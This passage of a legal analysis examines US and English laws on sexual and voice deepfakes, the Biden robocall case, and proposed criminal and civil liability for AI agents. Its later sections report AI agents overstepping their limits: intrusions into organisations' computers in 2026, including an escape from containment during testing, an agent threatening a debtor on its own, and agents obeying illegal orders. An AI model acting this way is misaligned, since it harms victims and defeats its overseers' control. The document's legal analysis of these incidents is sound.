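| Pennsylvania (2025) | Passing off a forged digital likeness as genuine | Intent to defraud or injure, or knowingly helping someone who has it | No separate offence | Yes, under general state law | Non-sexual fakes, including voices |
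| Washington (2025) | Distributing a forged digital likeness as genuine | Intent to defraud, harass, threaten or intimidate, or another unlawful purpose | No separate offence | Yes, under general state law | Non-sexual fakes, including voices |
| Sexual Offences Act 2003, as amended (England) | Sharing intimate images, real or fake, or making or requesting fakes | Intent, without a reasonable belief in consent | Yes, even if no image exists | Only for the more serious offences | Making a fake that nobody else sees |
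| AI Fraud Accountability Act (US bill) | Posing as a real or imaginary person in a realistic fake | Intent to defraud | Only threats to commit this fraud | No | A named offence and civil enforcement |

### The Take It Down Act

The *TAKE IT DOWN Act*, which became U.S. law on May 19, 2025, prohibits people from using an "interactive computer service" to knowingly publish certain intimate images of an identifiable person. According to the Congressional Research Service, courts read "interactive computer service" broadly enough to cover most online applications and services. The Act covers both real images and "digital forgeries", which are intimate images that someone made or altered with software and that a reasonable person could not distinguish from real ones.

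When a forgery shows an adult, prosecutors must prove that the person did not consent to its publication, that the person had not voluntarily exposed what it shows in a public or commercial setting, and that it is not a matter of public concern. They must also prove either that the publisher intended harm or that the publication caused it. A man who posts a fake nude of a colleague can therefore be guilty if it damages her reputation or mental health, even if he meant no harm. When the forgery shows a child, prosecutors do not need to prove harm, but they must prove that the publisher intended to abuse, humiliate, harass or degrade the child, or to sexually arouse someone.

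Threatening to publish an image is a separate offence from publishing it. The maximum prison sentence for publishing is the same whether the image is real or fake, but the maximum for threatening to publish differs between the two.

| Offence | Adult victim | Victim under 18 |
|---|---|---|
| Publishing a real or fake image | 2 years | 3 years |
| Threatening to publish a real image | 2 years | 3 years |
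| Threatening to publish a fake image | 18 months | 30 months |

Threatening to release a fake image may carry a lower maximum sentence because a threat to release a real one is also a threat to reveal something true and private. But a woman may be unable to prove that a convincing fake is fake. Congress set the same maximum sentence for publishing a fake as for publishing a real image, so it is hard to see why the maximum for threats should be different.

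The threat offence requires a purpose of intimidation, coercion, extortion or causing mental distress, so it can apply even when the offender demands nothing. Extortion under § 875(d) requires a demand for a "thing of value". That requirement was in doubt in Joshua Stilman's case because he wanted an influencer's attention. When the demand is for money, prosecutors may still prefer § 875(d), because its two-year maximum is slightly higher than the maximum for threatening to publish a fake of an adult.

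The Act's wording does not require the fake to exist when the offender makes the threat. He must threaten to do something that would be an offence, so the Act appears to cover a man who says he will make a realistic nude image of his former girlfriend and post it. It does not cover a man who threatens to post an obvious cartoon, because a cartoon is not a digital forgery.

The Act has no attempt provision. If a platform's filter blocks a fake nude image of a woman while a man is uploading it, he has probably committed no offence under the Act. But if he had first tried to frighten her by telling her he would post it, that threat would have been a crime.

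The Act's largest omission is that it covers only sexual material. It does not cover the cloned voice in Case 1, because a voice is not an image. If the man had sent the mother a fabricated video of her daughter tied to a chair, the Act would not cover that either, because the daughter would be clothed. It also does not cover a fake confession or a fake speech by a politician, however much damage it does.

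### The first prosecutions

James Strahler of Columbus, Ohio, whose threats were discussed earlier, is believed to be the first person convicted under the Act. According to the U.S. Attorney's Office for the Southern District of Ohio (*Columbus man pleads guilty to cyberstalking exes, creating AI-generated obscene material*), he harassed at least six women between December 2024 and June 2025. He had more than 24 AI platforms on his phone. He made pornographic videos that appeared to show one woman with her father and sent them to her co-workers. He demanded nude photographs from his victims' mothers and threatened to circulate fake images of their daughters if they refused.

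According to Beck's *Fake Images and Real Victims*, one of the women confided in Strahler about the anonymous messages. He sympathised and offered to leave his phone on so that she could always reach him. Beck reports that the indictment charged him with one count of publishing digital forgeries, two of cyberstalking and one of producing obscene images of child sexual abuse. The last count concerned videos he had made using the faces of boys from his community.

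Strahler pleaded guilty on April 7, 2026, and WHIO-TV later reported that he had received 15 years in prison. At most two of those years can come from the Take It Down Act, though 404 Media's *First 'Take It Down Act' Sentencing Puts Man Behind Bars* presents the sentence as the first under that law. Producing the obscene images of children carried up to 20 years, and each cyberstalking count carried up to five. The Act was also in force for only the last few weeks of his campaign.

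Strahler's guilty plea left open whether images count as digital forgeries when the victim can tell they are fake. Beck writes that the woman could tell the images were AI-generated because they looked glossy and mismatched and the body was not like hers. At a trial, Strahler's lawyer could have argued that they were not "indistinguishable" from real ones and so were not digital forgeries. The prosecution's best answer is that the test is what a reasonable person would see, and a co-worker who opens such a video knows much less about the woman's body than she does. Defendants will raise this argument again, and if it succeeds, a clumsy forger may go free despite humiliating someone as badly as a skilled one would.

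The next two defendants are accused of something that older laws covered less well. On May 20, 2026, prosecutors in Brooklyn unsealed complaints against Cornelius Shannon, 51, of New Jersey, and Arturo Hernandez, 20, of Texas. According to *Two Individuals Arrested for Publishing AI Deepfake Pornography* (U.S. Attorney's Office, Eastern District of New York), Shannon published at least 360 albums of deepfake pornography showing about 90 women since the Act took effect. Hernandez allegedly published about 113 albums showing about 50 women, some of them private individuals. Beck reports that one album started from ordinary graduation pictures in a high school yearbook. Each man faces up to two years in prison if convicted.

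Neither man is accused of demanding anything or threatening anyone. Cyberstalking requires an intent to harass, intimidate or otherwise harm a victim, and a man who posts fakes of actresses to entertain strangers can argue that he never expected the actresses to find out. Under the Take It Down Act, prosecutors can rely on the harm that the publication caused. The authorities also used the Act in June 2026 to seize two domains that hosted hundreds of thousands of deepfake images and videos, according to the U.S. Attorney's Office, District of New Jersey's *United States Seizes Domain Names Publishing Nude Digital Forgeries of Famous Women*.

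### Impersonation that is not sexual

Federal law has long made it a crime to pose as a federal officer or employee and either act as one or use the pretence to demand or obtain money, a document or another thing of value (18 U.S.C. § 912). The maximum sentence is three years. Because a demand is enough, the offence can be complete even if the victim hands over nothing. Congress removed the words "intent to defraud" from the statute in 1948, and appeals courts have since disagreed about whether prosecutors must still prove that intent.

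Section 912 covers impersonation with a cloned voice as well as with a stolen badge. In 2025 someone used AI to imitate the voice of Marco Rubio, the secretary of state, in messages to foreign ministers and American politicians. If the sender was trying to exercise Rubio's authority, the statute would apply. It doesn't help the mother in Case 1, because her daughter is not a federal officer. For the same reason, it doesn't cover the impersonation of a bank manager or a company's chief executive.

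State laws fill much of that gap. Beck notes that almost every state had passed at least one deepfake law before Congress acted, although many of these laws cover only sexual images or elections. New Jersey, Pennsylvania and Washington each passed a broader law in 2025.

New Jersey's law matters most for someone caught before making the call. It makes creating deceptive audio or visual media for use in a crime an offence, with a maximum sentence of five years in prison. Under an ordinary law of attempt, cloning the daughter's voice is one of the steps less certain to count as an attempt. In New Jersey, the man commits a complete offence if he makes the clone for a ransom call, even if he hasn't yet looked up the mother's number. England's Fraud Act 2006 treats articles used in fraud in roughly the same way.

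Washington's law, which expanded the offence of criminal impersonation, applies at a later stage, when someone knowingly distributes a "forged digital likeness" as genuine with intent to defraud, harass, threaten or intimidate someone, or for another unlawful purpose. Playing the clone to the mother would probably count as distribution, but keeping it on a laptop would not. The offence is a gross misdemeanour with a maximum of just under a year in jail, so a prosecutor with evidence of extortion would have little use for it. It is more useful against someone who circulates a fake recording of a headteacher making racist remarks without asking for money.

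Pennsylvania's offence of digital forgery carries a maximum of five years in prison, or seven if the fake is part of a scheme to defraud, coerce or steal. Like Washington's law, it covers voices. It also requires culpable intent or knowledge, which excludes most jokes and films.

In Case 2, the provider stopped the agent before it made a clone, so even New Jersey prosecutors would have to charge an attempt to create one. They could, because all three states have general attempt statutes that use a version of the substantial-step test.

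### Intimate images in England

English law criminalised sharing intimate deepfakes before the Take It Down Act did. Section 66B of the Sexual Offences Act 2003, added in 2023, makes it an offence to share an intimate photograph or film of someone without their consent and without reasonably believing that they consent. The section also covers images that only appear to show the person, including deepfakes. The basic offence requires no particular motive, but the maximum sentence rises to two years if the offender acted to cause alarm, distress or humiliation, or to obtain sexual gratification.

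Threatening to share an image also carries up to two years in prison. The offender must intend the victim, or someone who knows her, to fear that he will carry out the threat, or be reckless about whether they will fear this. Parliament expressly provided that prosecutors do not have to prove that the image exists. In England, a man who threatens to share a nude deepfake of a woman can therefore be guilty even if he has no such image.

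Since February 2026 it has also been an offence in England to create a fake intimate image of an adult without consent, or to ask for one, under sections that the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 added. Unlike the Take It Down Act, these sections apply even to a man who makes such an image for himself and shows it to nobody. Asking for an image is an offence even if nobody makes it. This partly fills a gap in the general law, because the Criminal Attempts Act does not apply to offences that only magistrates can try, such as creating a fake image.

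Parliament has created no equivalent for voices or for images that are not intimate. English prosecutors would not need a deepfake offence in Case 1, because they would charge the man with blackmail and fraud.

### The AI Fraud Accountability Act

Congress is considering a bill that would cover voices. Senators Tim Sheehy and Lisa Blunt Rochester introduced S. 3982, the *AI Fraud Accountability Act of 2026*, on March 4, 2026. Representatives Vern Buchanan and Darren Soto introduced the House version, H.R. 7786, the *AI Fraud Accountability Act* (2026), the same day, and it went to four committees. In late August, PolicyRisk's tracking page, *AI Fraud Accountability Act of 2026*, still listed the Senate bill as introduced.

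The Senate text would make it a crime to pose as someone in a "digital impersonation", in interstate or foreign communications, with intent both to have people take it as genuine and to defraud someone of "any money, paper, document, or thing of value". The three-year maximum sentence comes from § 912, as does that list, almost word for word. A digital impersonation is an image or recording that a reasonable person could not distinguish from a real one. It can depict a real or imaginary person, so the offence would also cover a romance fraudster who invents a soldier with a convincing face and voice.

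The man in Case 1 would be guilty of the new offense if his call crossed a state or national border, because he posed as the daughter by playing her cloned sobs and meant to get $10,000 by doing so. It would not matter that he then spoke as himself or that the mother refused to pay. But the extortion and wire fraud charges he already faces carry up to 20 years each and do not depend on how good the clone is. The new charge would be harder to prove and carry a much lower maximum sentence.

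The bill would add nothing in Case 2. The agent never made the call, so it never posed as anyone, and the bill has no attempt clause. Existing wire fraud law applies at an earlier stage and also covers attempts.

The bill contains a clause on threats, modelled on the one in the Take It Down Act. The clause makes sense in that Act because blackmailers often threaten to publish intimate images. In the bill, it would punish threats to commit impersonation fraud, but fraudsters do not usually threaten their victims first. It might apply to a man who threatens to clone a financial adviser's voice and defraud the adviser's clients unless the adviser pays him. It would not apply to the threat in Case 1, which was to hurt the daughter.

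Much of the bill's practical value comes from its enforcement provisions. It would let the Federal Trade Commission bring civil cases over the same conduct, and would require the commission to identify the ten foreign countries where most violations originate and the attorney general to review agreements with police forces there. It would also apply to offenders abroad. Because so many of these calls come from other countries, help with finding the callers may be more useful than another charge against them.

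Other bills rely more on penalties. The Lobby News's *S. 3354* describes a December 2025 Senate bill that would require callers to disclose AI use in robocalls and increase the penalties for certain violations involving AI impersonation by voice or text. The AI Fraud Deterrence Act, which Representatives Ted Lieu and Neal Dunn introduced in November 2025, would raise the maximum penalties for fraud and money laundering committed with AI. A higher maximum does not make any lawful act a crime. It also seems unlikely to deter a caller who already risks 20 years in prison and does not expect to be caught. The *Artificial Intelligence Scam Prevention Act*, also before Congress, begins with a finding that phone and text scammers stole more than $1.4 billion from Americans in 2024, when courts could already impose those long sentences.

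### The fake Biden calls

The best-known criminal trial over a cloned voice ended in an acquittal. On January 21, 2024, two days before New Hampshire's presidential primary, political consultant Steve Kramer arranged 9,581 calls to likely Democratic voters. The calls played an imitation of President Biden's voice dismissing Republican tactics as "a bunch of malarkey" and telling listeners to save their votes for November. Kramer wrote the script, and a New Orleans magician made the recording for $150.

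State prosecutors charged Steven Kramer under two laws that do not mention AI. The first prohibits voter suppression, which the New Hampshire Department of Justice's *Steven Kramer Charged with Voter Suppression Over AI-Generated President Biden Robocalls* (2024) describes as "knowingly attempting to prevent or deter another person from voting" on deceptive or misleading grounds. Because an attempt is enough, prosecutors did not have to prove that the calls stopped anyone from voting. The second makes it a misdemeanour to place a telephone call and falsely claim to be a candidate. Other companies had transmitted the calls, so prosecutors alleged that Kramer acted himself or through people for whom he was legally accountable.

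Prosecutors originally brought 13 voter suppression counts and 13 impersonation counts across four counties. New Hampshire Public Radio's *Political operative who admitted to creating fake Biden robocalls found not guilty* (2025) reports that a single trial in Belknap County covered 11 of each. Each voter suppression count carried up to seven years in prison and each impersonation count up to a year in jail.

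Kramer admitted he was behind the calls and testified that he wanted to warn people about AI. According to Ramer's *New Hampshire jury acquits consultant behind AI robocalls mimicking Biden*, his main legal arguments had little to do with the technology. He argued that the voter suppression law did not cover the primary because the Democratic National Committee had not sanctioned it, making it a meaningless straw poll. He also argued that he had not impersonated a candidate, because the message never gave Biden's name and Biden had not put himself on the ballot. On June 13, 2025, the jury acquitted him on all 22 counts.

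Jurors do not give reasons, so the verdict does not show that old laws cannot cover synthetic speech. Nobody seems to have argued that a cloned voice could not impersonate someone. The prosecution's difficulty was that both laws depended on narrow facts about the election. Under a law against posing as a "candidate", the defence can dispute whether the person imitated was a candidate, even if the imitation is perfect. Blackmail and wire fraud have no such condition, so the man in Case 1 could not use Kramer's defence. The jurors may also have believed that Kramer wanted to raise an alarm, although a good motive is not a defence to knowingly trying to deter voters.

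New Hampshire has made it a felony to create or distribute a deepfake of an identifiable person for purposes that include harassing, defaming or extorting someone. The law took effect after Kramer's calls. It would have removed one of his arguments, since a voice can be recognisable without a name, but prosecutors would still have had to prove a harmful purpose, which he denied.

The FCC, the federal telephone regulator, had an easier case because it focused on the telephone number. The calls appeared to come from a number linked to a former state party chair who was helping to run a write-in campaign for Biden. The FCC's *Forfeiture Order* (2024) fined Kramer $6 million under the Truth in Caller ID Act, which prohibits sending false caller information with intent to defraud, cause harm or wrongfully obtain something of value. A violation does not depend on the content of the call, although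 the FCC noted that a cloned voice can be further evidence of intent. Inside Global Tech's *FCC Fines Political Consultant $6 Million for AI-Based Deepfake Robocalls* (2024) points out that the FCC did not accuse him of breaking the separate law on robocalls, even though it had ruled that year that the law's restrictions on artificial voices cover AI-generated ones.

Kramer has refused to pay. He also lost a civil suit by the League of Women Voters because he failed to appear, so the case did not test the arguments that had worked with the jury. In November 2025, a federal judge ordered him to pay $7,500 to each of three voters and banned him from doing the same thing anywhere in the country (Insurance Journal, 2025).

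### Whether these laws restrict too much speech

American courts can strike down a law as overbroad if it prohibits a substantial amount of protected speech relative to what it may lawfully prohibit. Speech does not lose protection just because it is false. In *United States v. Alvarez* (2012), the Supreme Court struck down a law against lying about military medals, but the lead opinion distinguished that law from laws against fraud and against impersonating officials, including § 912.

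That distinction protects the AI Fraud Accountability Act well, because the bill would punish only people who intend to defraud. Senator Blunt Rochester's office also stresses a clause that preserves parody, satire and journalism. The clause probably changes little, since Congress cannot override the First Amendment and an honest satirist has no intent to defraud. Laws that don't require intent to defraud are more vulnerable. In August 2025, a federal judge struck down a California law on deceptive election deepfakes after a challenge by a man who made parody campaign videos.

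The Take It Down Act has attracted stronger criticism. In *A Takedown of the Take It Down Act* (2025), Miers accepts that fake intimate images do serious harm but calls the Act "a weapon of mass censorship". This objection is strongest against the rule that platforms must remove an intimate image within 48 hours of a valid request. A cautious platform may delete lawful pictures because it has no time to check them. Platforms also face civil enforcement if they fail to remove images, but the Act shields them if they remove too much in good faith.

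The criminal offences are narrower, but Senator Cory Booker still briefly delayed the bill over vague language and potentially overbroad criminal penalties, Beck reports. The rule that actual harm can replace intent is the hardest part to defend, because a publisher may not foresee how someone will react. The other requirements limit that rule's effect. In July 2025 the television comedy *South Park* showed a realistic fake of a naked President Trump in a desert. He may well have disliked it, but it was not a digital forgery because a reasonable viewer would not have thought it authentic. A convincing fake nude of a politician, presented as real, is much harder to justify as satire.

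Laws that ban tools are riskier than laws that ban publication, because they also affect people who would never misuse the tools. A law against publishing fake nudes can depend on what the publisher did to the victim. Minnesota has tried to ban "nudification" technology, which removes people's clothes from pictures, and xAI, the company behind the chatbot Grok, has sued to block the law. Masnick (2026), in *The Worst Person You Know Just Filed A Good First Amendment Lawsuit*, dislikes both the apps and xAI's owner but thinks the ban covers far too much and is pretty clearly unconstitutional.

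### Whether they duplicate older laws

Prosecutors still use the older offences, even for sexual deepfakes. In June 2026, the U.S. Attorney's Office for the Northern District of Georgia announced a cyberstalking charge under a law that predates the technology (*New York man faces federal cyberstalking charge after posting AI-generated nude images*, 2026). Strahler would have gone to prison for a long time even without the Take It Down Act. The argument that existing law is enough is even stronger for cloned-voice extortion.

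Supporters of the AI Fraud Accountability Act, including an advocacy group quoted by Representative Vern Buchanan's office, reply that legislators wrote the older fraud laws before ordinary people could copy a voice or a face in minutes. That is true but does not answer the objection, since a law can cover a method its drafters never imagined. Congress first banned extortion threats sent across state lines in 1934, and the current version, § 875, easily covers the call in Case 1. A better reply is that with a specific offence, police officers, who may have dismissed such complaints, know exactly what to look for. A specific offence also names the wrong accurately, because a woman whose face appears in hundreds of fake videos has suffered something different from stalking.

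Those replies work better for intimate images, where the new laws also close gaps, than for voice scams, where they mostly duplicate existing crimes. A duplicate offence can even weaken a prosecution. If Congress created a three-year offence for cloned-voice fraud, a fake kidnapper who now risks 20 years might negotiate a plea to the lesser charge.

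## What would proposed laws on AI agents change?

Bills on AI agents address cases where an agent does something that would be a crime if a person did it, but prosecutors have nobody to charge. Their sponsors mostly want to make it easier to hold companies responsible. The bills differ in which crimes they cover, and the best-known one in Congress covers only hacking.

### The AI Agent Accountability Act

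On September 30, 2026, Senator Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, chaired a hearing on AI agents that had broken into several organisations' computers that summer. According to Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026), he argued that an agent is a product, and that its makers should be responsible if they make it recklessly and it shuts down a bank or a hospital's emergency room. The next day he and Chris Murphy, a Connecticut Democrat, announced the AI Agent Accountability Act.

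The bill would amend the CFAA, the federal hacking statute, to make "AI agent operators" and "AI agent developers" criminally and civilly liable. Roll Call describes operators as users, so the term may cover the person who sets an agent's task as well as the firm that runs it.

Press accounts disagree about the mental state the bill requires of operators. If the agent in Case 3 had broken into the relative's voicemail to get recordings of his voice, the firm's guilt could depend on which account is right. Mills (2026), in *AI Agents Hacking Escapes CFAA Charges Due to 1986 Law*, describes an operator who knowingly runs an agent that recklessly causes damage or loss by hacking. On that wording, the firm might be guilty just for knowingly running the agent. Taiwanese journalist 葉 (2026), in *美國參議員推AI Agent責任法案 防範惡意自動化攻擊*, describes an operator who knows that the agent will recklessly cause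 such damage, and nobody at the firm knew that. Roll Call reports that users would be liable for "reckless deployment", which would require someone at the firm to have noticed the risk and run the agent anyway.

The first two versions also refer to an agent that acts recklessly, so a court would have to decide whether software can be aware of a risk. "Reckless deployment" avoids this problem because it concerns the state of mind of whoever deploys the agent.

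Mills and 葉 agree that a developer would be liable if it failed to use reasonable safeguards against hacking when it knew, or had reason to know, what its agent could do. "Reason to know" is close to negligence. After the incidents of 2026, any developer of a leading model has reason to know that the model can hack, so a trial would be mostly about the safeguards. Roll Call describes the same rule as "reckless design", which would be harder to prove than negligence. The difference could decide whether someone goes to prison, since 葉 reports that Murphy thinks executives might face jail.

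The bill would also let the US attorney general and state attorneys general pursue operators and developers who attempt or conspire to commit hacking offences, according to 葉. The CFAA already covers attempt and conspiracy, but the role for the states would be new. States do not normally prosecute federal crimes, so they might be limited to civil suits.

Unless the bill changes the rule that an attempt requires intent, an attempt charge would fail against a careless company whose agent is blocked by a bank's firewall. The CFAA counts the cost of responding to an offence as a loss, so what the bank spends on investigating might be enough for the completed offence. If it is not, the bill would leave the same gap as in Case 3 when a filter blocks the threat.

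Accounts also differ on whether the senators have introduced the bill. On October 1, Roll Call called it "upcoming", and a news release from Hawley, carried by Targeted News Service, said the senators had "announced" it. Graham (2026), in *AI firms should be held liable for their models’ actions, lawmakers say*, wrote the same day that they had introduced it. A day later, LaCasse wrote in *US Senate subcommittee tackles rogue AI risks, accountability* that they planned to introduce it. None of these sources reports a vote. Hawley also faces opposition within his own party. Most Republicans at the hearing stressed competition with China, and the White House had just announced voluntary safety commitments from AI companies, which President Trump called "morally binding".

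Johnson reports that Leonard Bailey, the former Justice Department official, doubts that amending the CFAA would help, because such laws are supposed to be technology neutral. Congress could partly address that objection by writing the rule to cover any automated system.

The bill's narrow scope is a bigger limitation. The agent in Case 3 cloned a voice and sent a message without breaking into anything, so the bill would not make the firm guilty, whichever version of its mental-state requirement is correct. The bill could matter in Case 2 if the agent had hacked the daughter's phone backup to get recordings. At present the man could answer that he never intended to enter her account, but under the bill he might be liable for running the agent recklessly.

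### Florida's proposal

Florida's attorney general, James Uthmeier, wants a law that covers more than hacking. On September 8, 2026, he called for criminal penalties for corporations running chatbots that engage in crime. He was already investigating OpenAI over the Florida State University shooting (Perry, 2026, *Uthmeier wants penalties for corporations with AI chatbots that contribute to crimes*). Mark Glass, who heads the state's police agency, made the proposal with him (WFTV, 2026, *Florida AG Uthmeier proposes criminal sanctions for AI chatbots*).

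Florida's proposal targets companies with "practical control" over a system's design, training, deployment and safety settings, according to WUWF's *AG Uthmeier seeks new penalties for chatbot companies abetting crimes* (2026). A convicted company could have to pay large fines and compensate victims. A court could also suspend its activity in the state or appoint a monitor to supervise it. Suspension would be the harshest penalty and would also cut off every customer there who used the chatbot lawfully.

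The news site Forkast describes a wider group of defendants, including owners, distributors and anyone who profits from the system. A firm that resells access to a chatbot profits from it but usually cannot change how it was trained, so the two descriptions would treat that firm differently.

Federal food law already has a rule based on control. In *United States v. Park* (1975), the Supreme Court upheld the conviction of a supermarket chain's president, who had been fined $250 over rats in a Baltimore warehouse. Prosecutors had to prove only that he had the authority to prevent or correct the problem and failed to do so, not that he wanted the rats there or had been dishonest about them.

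It is unclear whether Florida would go as far as *Park*. Uthmeier argues that companies must answer for how their technology is designed, controlled and used, according to *Florida AG proposes criminal penalties for AI companies over chatbot crimes* (Espy, 2026). Forkast reports that the proposal builds on the state's law of aiding and abetting, which requires intent that the crime be committed. The proposal would mostly add penalties if prosecutors still had to prove that intent. If they instead only had to prove that the company controlled the technology, a company could be guilty because a criminal had used its chatbot, even if nobody at the company knew about him.

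In Case 2, the provider had practical control of the agent and used that control to stop the crime. A law without a defence for reasonable precautions might still expose the provider to prosecution if the man had already committed an attempt. Aiding and abetting requires a crime to assist, and in Case 3 no human committed one. The legislature would therefore have to treat the agent's conduct as the crime, an awkward step that Utah's law on prompting also takes.

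The September reports describe a call for legislation, not a bill with a number. Florida's next regular legislative session starts in March 2027.

### California's rule against blaming the machine

California's AB 316, which stops civil defendants from blaming an AI system's autonomy, is narrower than these proposals and already in force. Ilia Kolochenko, a cybersecurity lawyer, thinks existing law already makes whoever deployed an agent responsible for it, according to an article carried by his company, ImmuniWeb.

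AB 316 creates no new claim, so the plaintiff still has to prove an existing one, and the defendant can still argue that it was careful, that the harm was unforeseeable or that someone else caused it. Suppose the debtor in Case 3 lives in California. The state's debt collection law bans threats of physical force and, unlike the main federal law, generally covers businesses that collect their own debts. AB 316 would stop the firm from arguing that the agent generated the threat on its own. The firm could still defend itself by showing that the violation was unintentional and that it had reasonable procedures to prevent one.

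The proposed laws would not settle whether anyone is guilty of a crime. A criminal defendant doesn't need a special defence that the agent acted autonomously, because the prosecution has to prove the mental state. If the agent acted without instructions, that is evidence that nobody at the firm intended a threat. A rule that stopped the firm from raising that evidence would not prove that someone there intended one.

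A state could still try to write a criminal version. In *Montana v. Egelhoff* (1996), the Supreme Court held 5–4 that Montana could stop jurors from considering a defendant's drunkenness in deciding whether he had killed purposely or knowingly. A legislature might similarly tell jurors to ignore an agent's autonomy. But Egelhoff's jurors had other evidence of intent, since the killer had shot two people in the head. In Case 3, the agent's actions are the only evidence that anyone chose to threaten the debtor.

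### Strict liability

Paul Ohm, who testified at Hawley's hearing, would go further in civil law. LaCasse reports that Ohm suggested letting victims sue developers and deployers under the CFAA when an agent commits a cyberattack. He recommended strict liability for deaths and serious physical injuries, so the victim would not have to prove carelessness. Krook also considers strict liability as an answer to the responsibility gap.

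LawAI, a research institute, recommends making developers and some deployers strictly liable for attacks on critical infrastructure and for harm from biological, chemical, radiological or nuclear weapons. One reason is that a court may decide that a criminal's deliberate act breaks the causal link between the developer and the harm. The victim can then sue only the criminal, who may have little money. Strict liability also avoids arguments about what counts as careful testing in a field where practice changes every few months.

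According to Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI* (2026), Ryan Calo, a law professor at the University of Washington, thinks courts are unlikely to impose strict liability on AI makers without new legislation, at least if they see AI as socially useful. None of these proposals would help the debtor in Case 3, who was frightened but not physically hurt.

Strict liability is harder to defend in criminal law than in civil law. A company that pays damages without fault is covering a business cost, much like insurance, but a conviction condemns the defendant and may send someone to prison. In *Morissette v. United States* (1952), a scrap collector had taken spent bomb casings from an Air Force range, believing they were abandoned. The Supreme Court reversed his conviction for theft of government property because the jury had not decided whether he intended to steal. The Court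 accepted that some regulatory offences require no intent, but noted that their penalties are usually small.

Courts have sometimes imposed more than small penalties. After eggs from an Iowa company caused a salmonella outbreak in 2010, its owner, Jack DeCoster, and its chief operating officer, Peter DeCoster, pleaded guilty under the rule in *Park* and were each sentenced to three months in prison. A federal appeals court upheld the sentences in 2016. The DeCosters had not admitted knowing that the eggs were contaminated, but the trial judge found that they knew or should have known of the risk, so the case is not an example of courts imprisoning people who had been careful.

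### An offence of running an agent without safeguards

Sachoulidou discusses a narrower option, an endangerment offence that would require proof that the company's safeguards were inadequate. The developer rule in the Hawley and Murphy bill is a version of this offence limited to hacking.

American environmental law shows how such an offence can work. Edward Hanousek supervised a railway project in Alaska. While he was at home, a backhoe operator on the project hit an unprotected oil pipeline, and oil spilled into the Skagway River. In *United States v. Hanousek* (1999), the Ninth Circuit upheld his conviction for negligently causing the discharge, for which he received six months in prison. The offence required an actual spill, but only ordinary carelessness in causing it.

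The offence that Sachoulidou discusses would not require harm, which fits Case 3 better. A blocked message would only be evidence of how the agent behaved. A court would ask whether the firm had tested the agent for threats and checked its outgoing messages, and the answer would not depend on whether the debtor received a threat.

"Reasonable" is hard to define. Calo says that norms for AI safety are still emerging, and a criminal law must tell people what it forbids. A legislature could name particular duties, such as scanning messages for threats, or let a regulator publish standards. Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 is similar. It generally protects the person in the driving seat from prosecution for how an approved self-driving car drives, and makes a company answerable to a regulator for the system. The company commits a crime if it gives the regulator false safety information or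 withholds information it should have provided, so the crime depends on what people did rather than on what the car may have intended.

### Agents that must obey the law

O'Keefe and colleagues propose dealing with the problem earlier, by requiring agents to obey the law. They worry about "AI henchmen" that follow even illegal orders from a user. A human henchman may refuse because he has a conscience or fears prison, but an agent will refuse only if its training or design makes it do so. They think the case for this requirement is especially strong when a government uses agents to exercise its powers.

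The law does not currently place duties on agents, so someone has to decide what it means for an agent to obey it. The "fictive" approach is to ask whether a human who did the same things would have broken the law. LawAI's *Why Give AI Agents Actual Legal Duties?* prefers to give agents duties of their own, mainly because agents may do things no human could, which would make the comparison difficult for judges and jurors. About 1,200 OpenAI agents took part in the Hugging Face attack, according to 葉, and no single employee could have worked like that. The comparison is easy in Case 3, however, because human debt collectors have long threatened people too.

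A law-following agent would have refused the man's instruction in Case 2 and sent the debtor in Case 3 an ordinary reminder. No other proposal would reliably prevent what happened in both cases. But a duty to build such agents needs a penalty for those who don't, so legislators would still have to choose between fault-based and strict liability. Enforcement would also be difficult because someone like the man in Case 2 would have good reason to choose an open-weight model, which he could run on his own hardware and strip of its safeguards.

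### Cases 2 and 3 under each proposal

None of these proposals is needed to prosecute the man in Case 2, because his purpose is clear. The table therefore shows how the proposals would affect the companies, except for the last row, which shows the effect on the agent.

| Proposal | What it covers | Case 2: the provider stops the agent | Case 3: the debtor gets the threat | Case 3: a filter blocks the threat |
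|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Agent Accountability Act | Hacking only | No effect | No effect | No effect |
| Florida proposal | Crimes in general | Provider possibly at risk | Firm or developer possibly guilty | Unclear |
| California's AB 316 | Civil claims for harm | No harm to claim for | Firm cannot blame the agent's autonomy | No harm to claim for |
| Ohm's strict liability | Death or serious injury from AI cyber incidents | No effect | No effect | No effect |
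| General safeguards offence | Unsafe deployment | Provider probably not guilty | Firm guilty if its safeguards were inadequate | Firm probably not guilty, since its filter worked |
| Duty to build law-following agents | Whatever laws the duty includes | Agent refuses the task | Agent makes no threat | Nothing to block |

The AI Agent Accountability Act is the only proposal confined to hacking, although Ohm's proposals also start from cyberattacks. Both probably start there because the publicly known incidents involving agents so far have been hacking. The same behaviour could produce a threat or a fraud, and a law written around the incidents of 2026 would then be too narrow.

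### The effect on safety testing

Most of the 2026 intrusions happened while developers were testing what their models could do. Thorough testing reveals a model's dangerous abilities, so a law that punished only companies that knew of those abilities would reward companies for not testing. The phrase "had reason to know" in the Hawley and Murphy bill reduces that problem, because a developer could not escape punishment by failing to test.

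The bill might still discourage companies from reporting what they find. Anthropic's intrusions, for example, became known because the company searched its own records. If the search had put its executives at risk of prison, their lawyers might have advised against it, or at least against publishing the results.

Congress could exempt testing, but a broad exemption would cover the incidents that prompted the bill. Protecting companies that report promptly seems better. Under American aviation rules, pilots who report an unintentional violation within ten days can usually avoid a penalty, though crimes and accidents are excluded. A similar rule for AI could protect a developer that reported an agent's escape and fixed the cause, but not one that repeated the test with the same faulty containment.

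### Whether civil law would do better

Several proposals would not change criminal law. Hawley and the Democratic senator Dick Durbin introduced the AI LEAD Act in 2025. According to a Senate Judiciary Committee summary, it would apply product liability law to AI, letting injured people and attorneys general sue developers over defective designs or missing warnings. Deployers could also be liable in some circumstances. *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal* (Wu, 2026) reports that Representative Lori Trahan's CLAIM Act would make it easier for third parties to sue developers. Ohm and others also think the Federal Trade Commission could use its existing powers to treat some agent attacks as unfair or deceptive business practices.

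Civil cases suit Case 3 better in some ways, because the debtor could recover money, would face a lower standard of proof, and would not have to find one guilty manager. Ryan Clarkson, whose law firm has sued several AI companies, told Axios that consumer protection and product liability law can already do much of what is needed. Calo expects that plaintiffs will usually have to prove negligence, which is harder than proving a product defect under strict liability. He thinks negligence cases can still push companies to improve their testing, as they have in computer security.

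But a large company may treat damages as a business expense, and a frightened debtor may not think his claim is worth hiring a lawyer over. He also has nothing to sue over if the company's filter blocks the threat.

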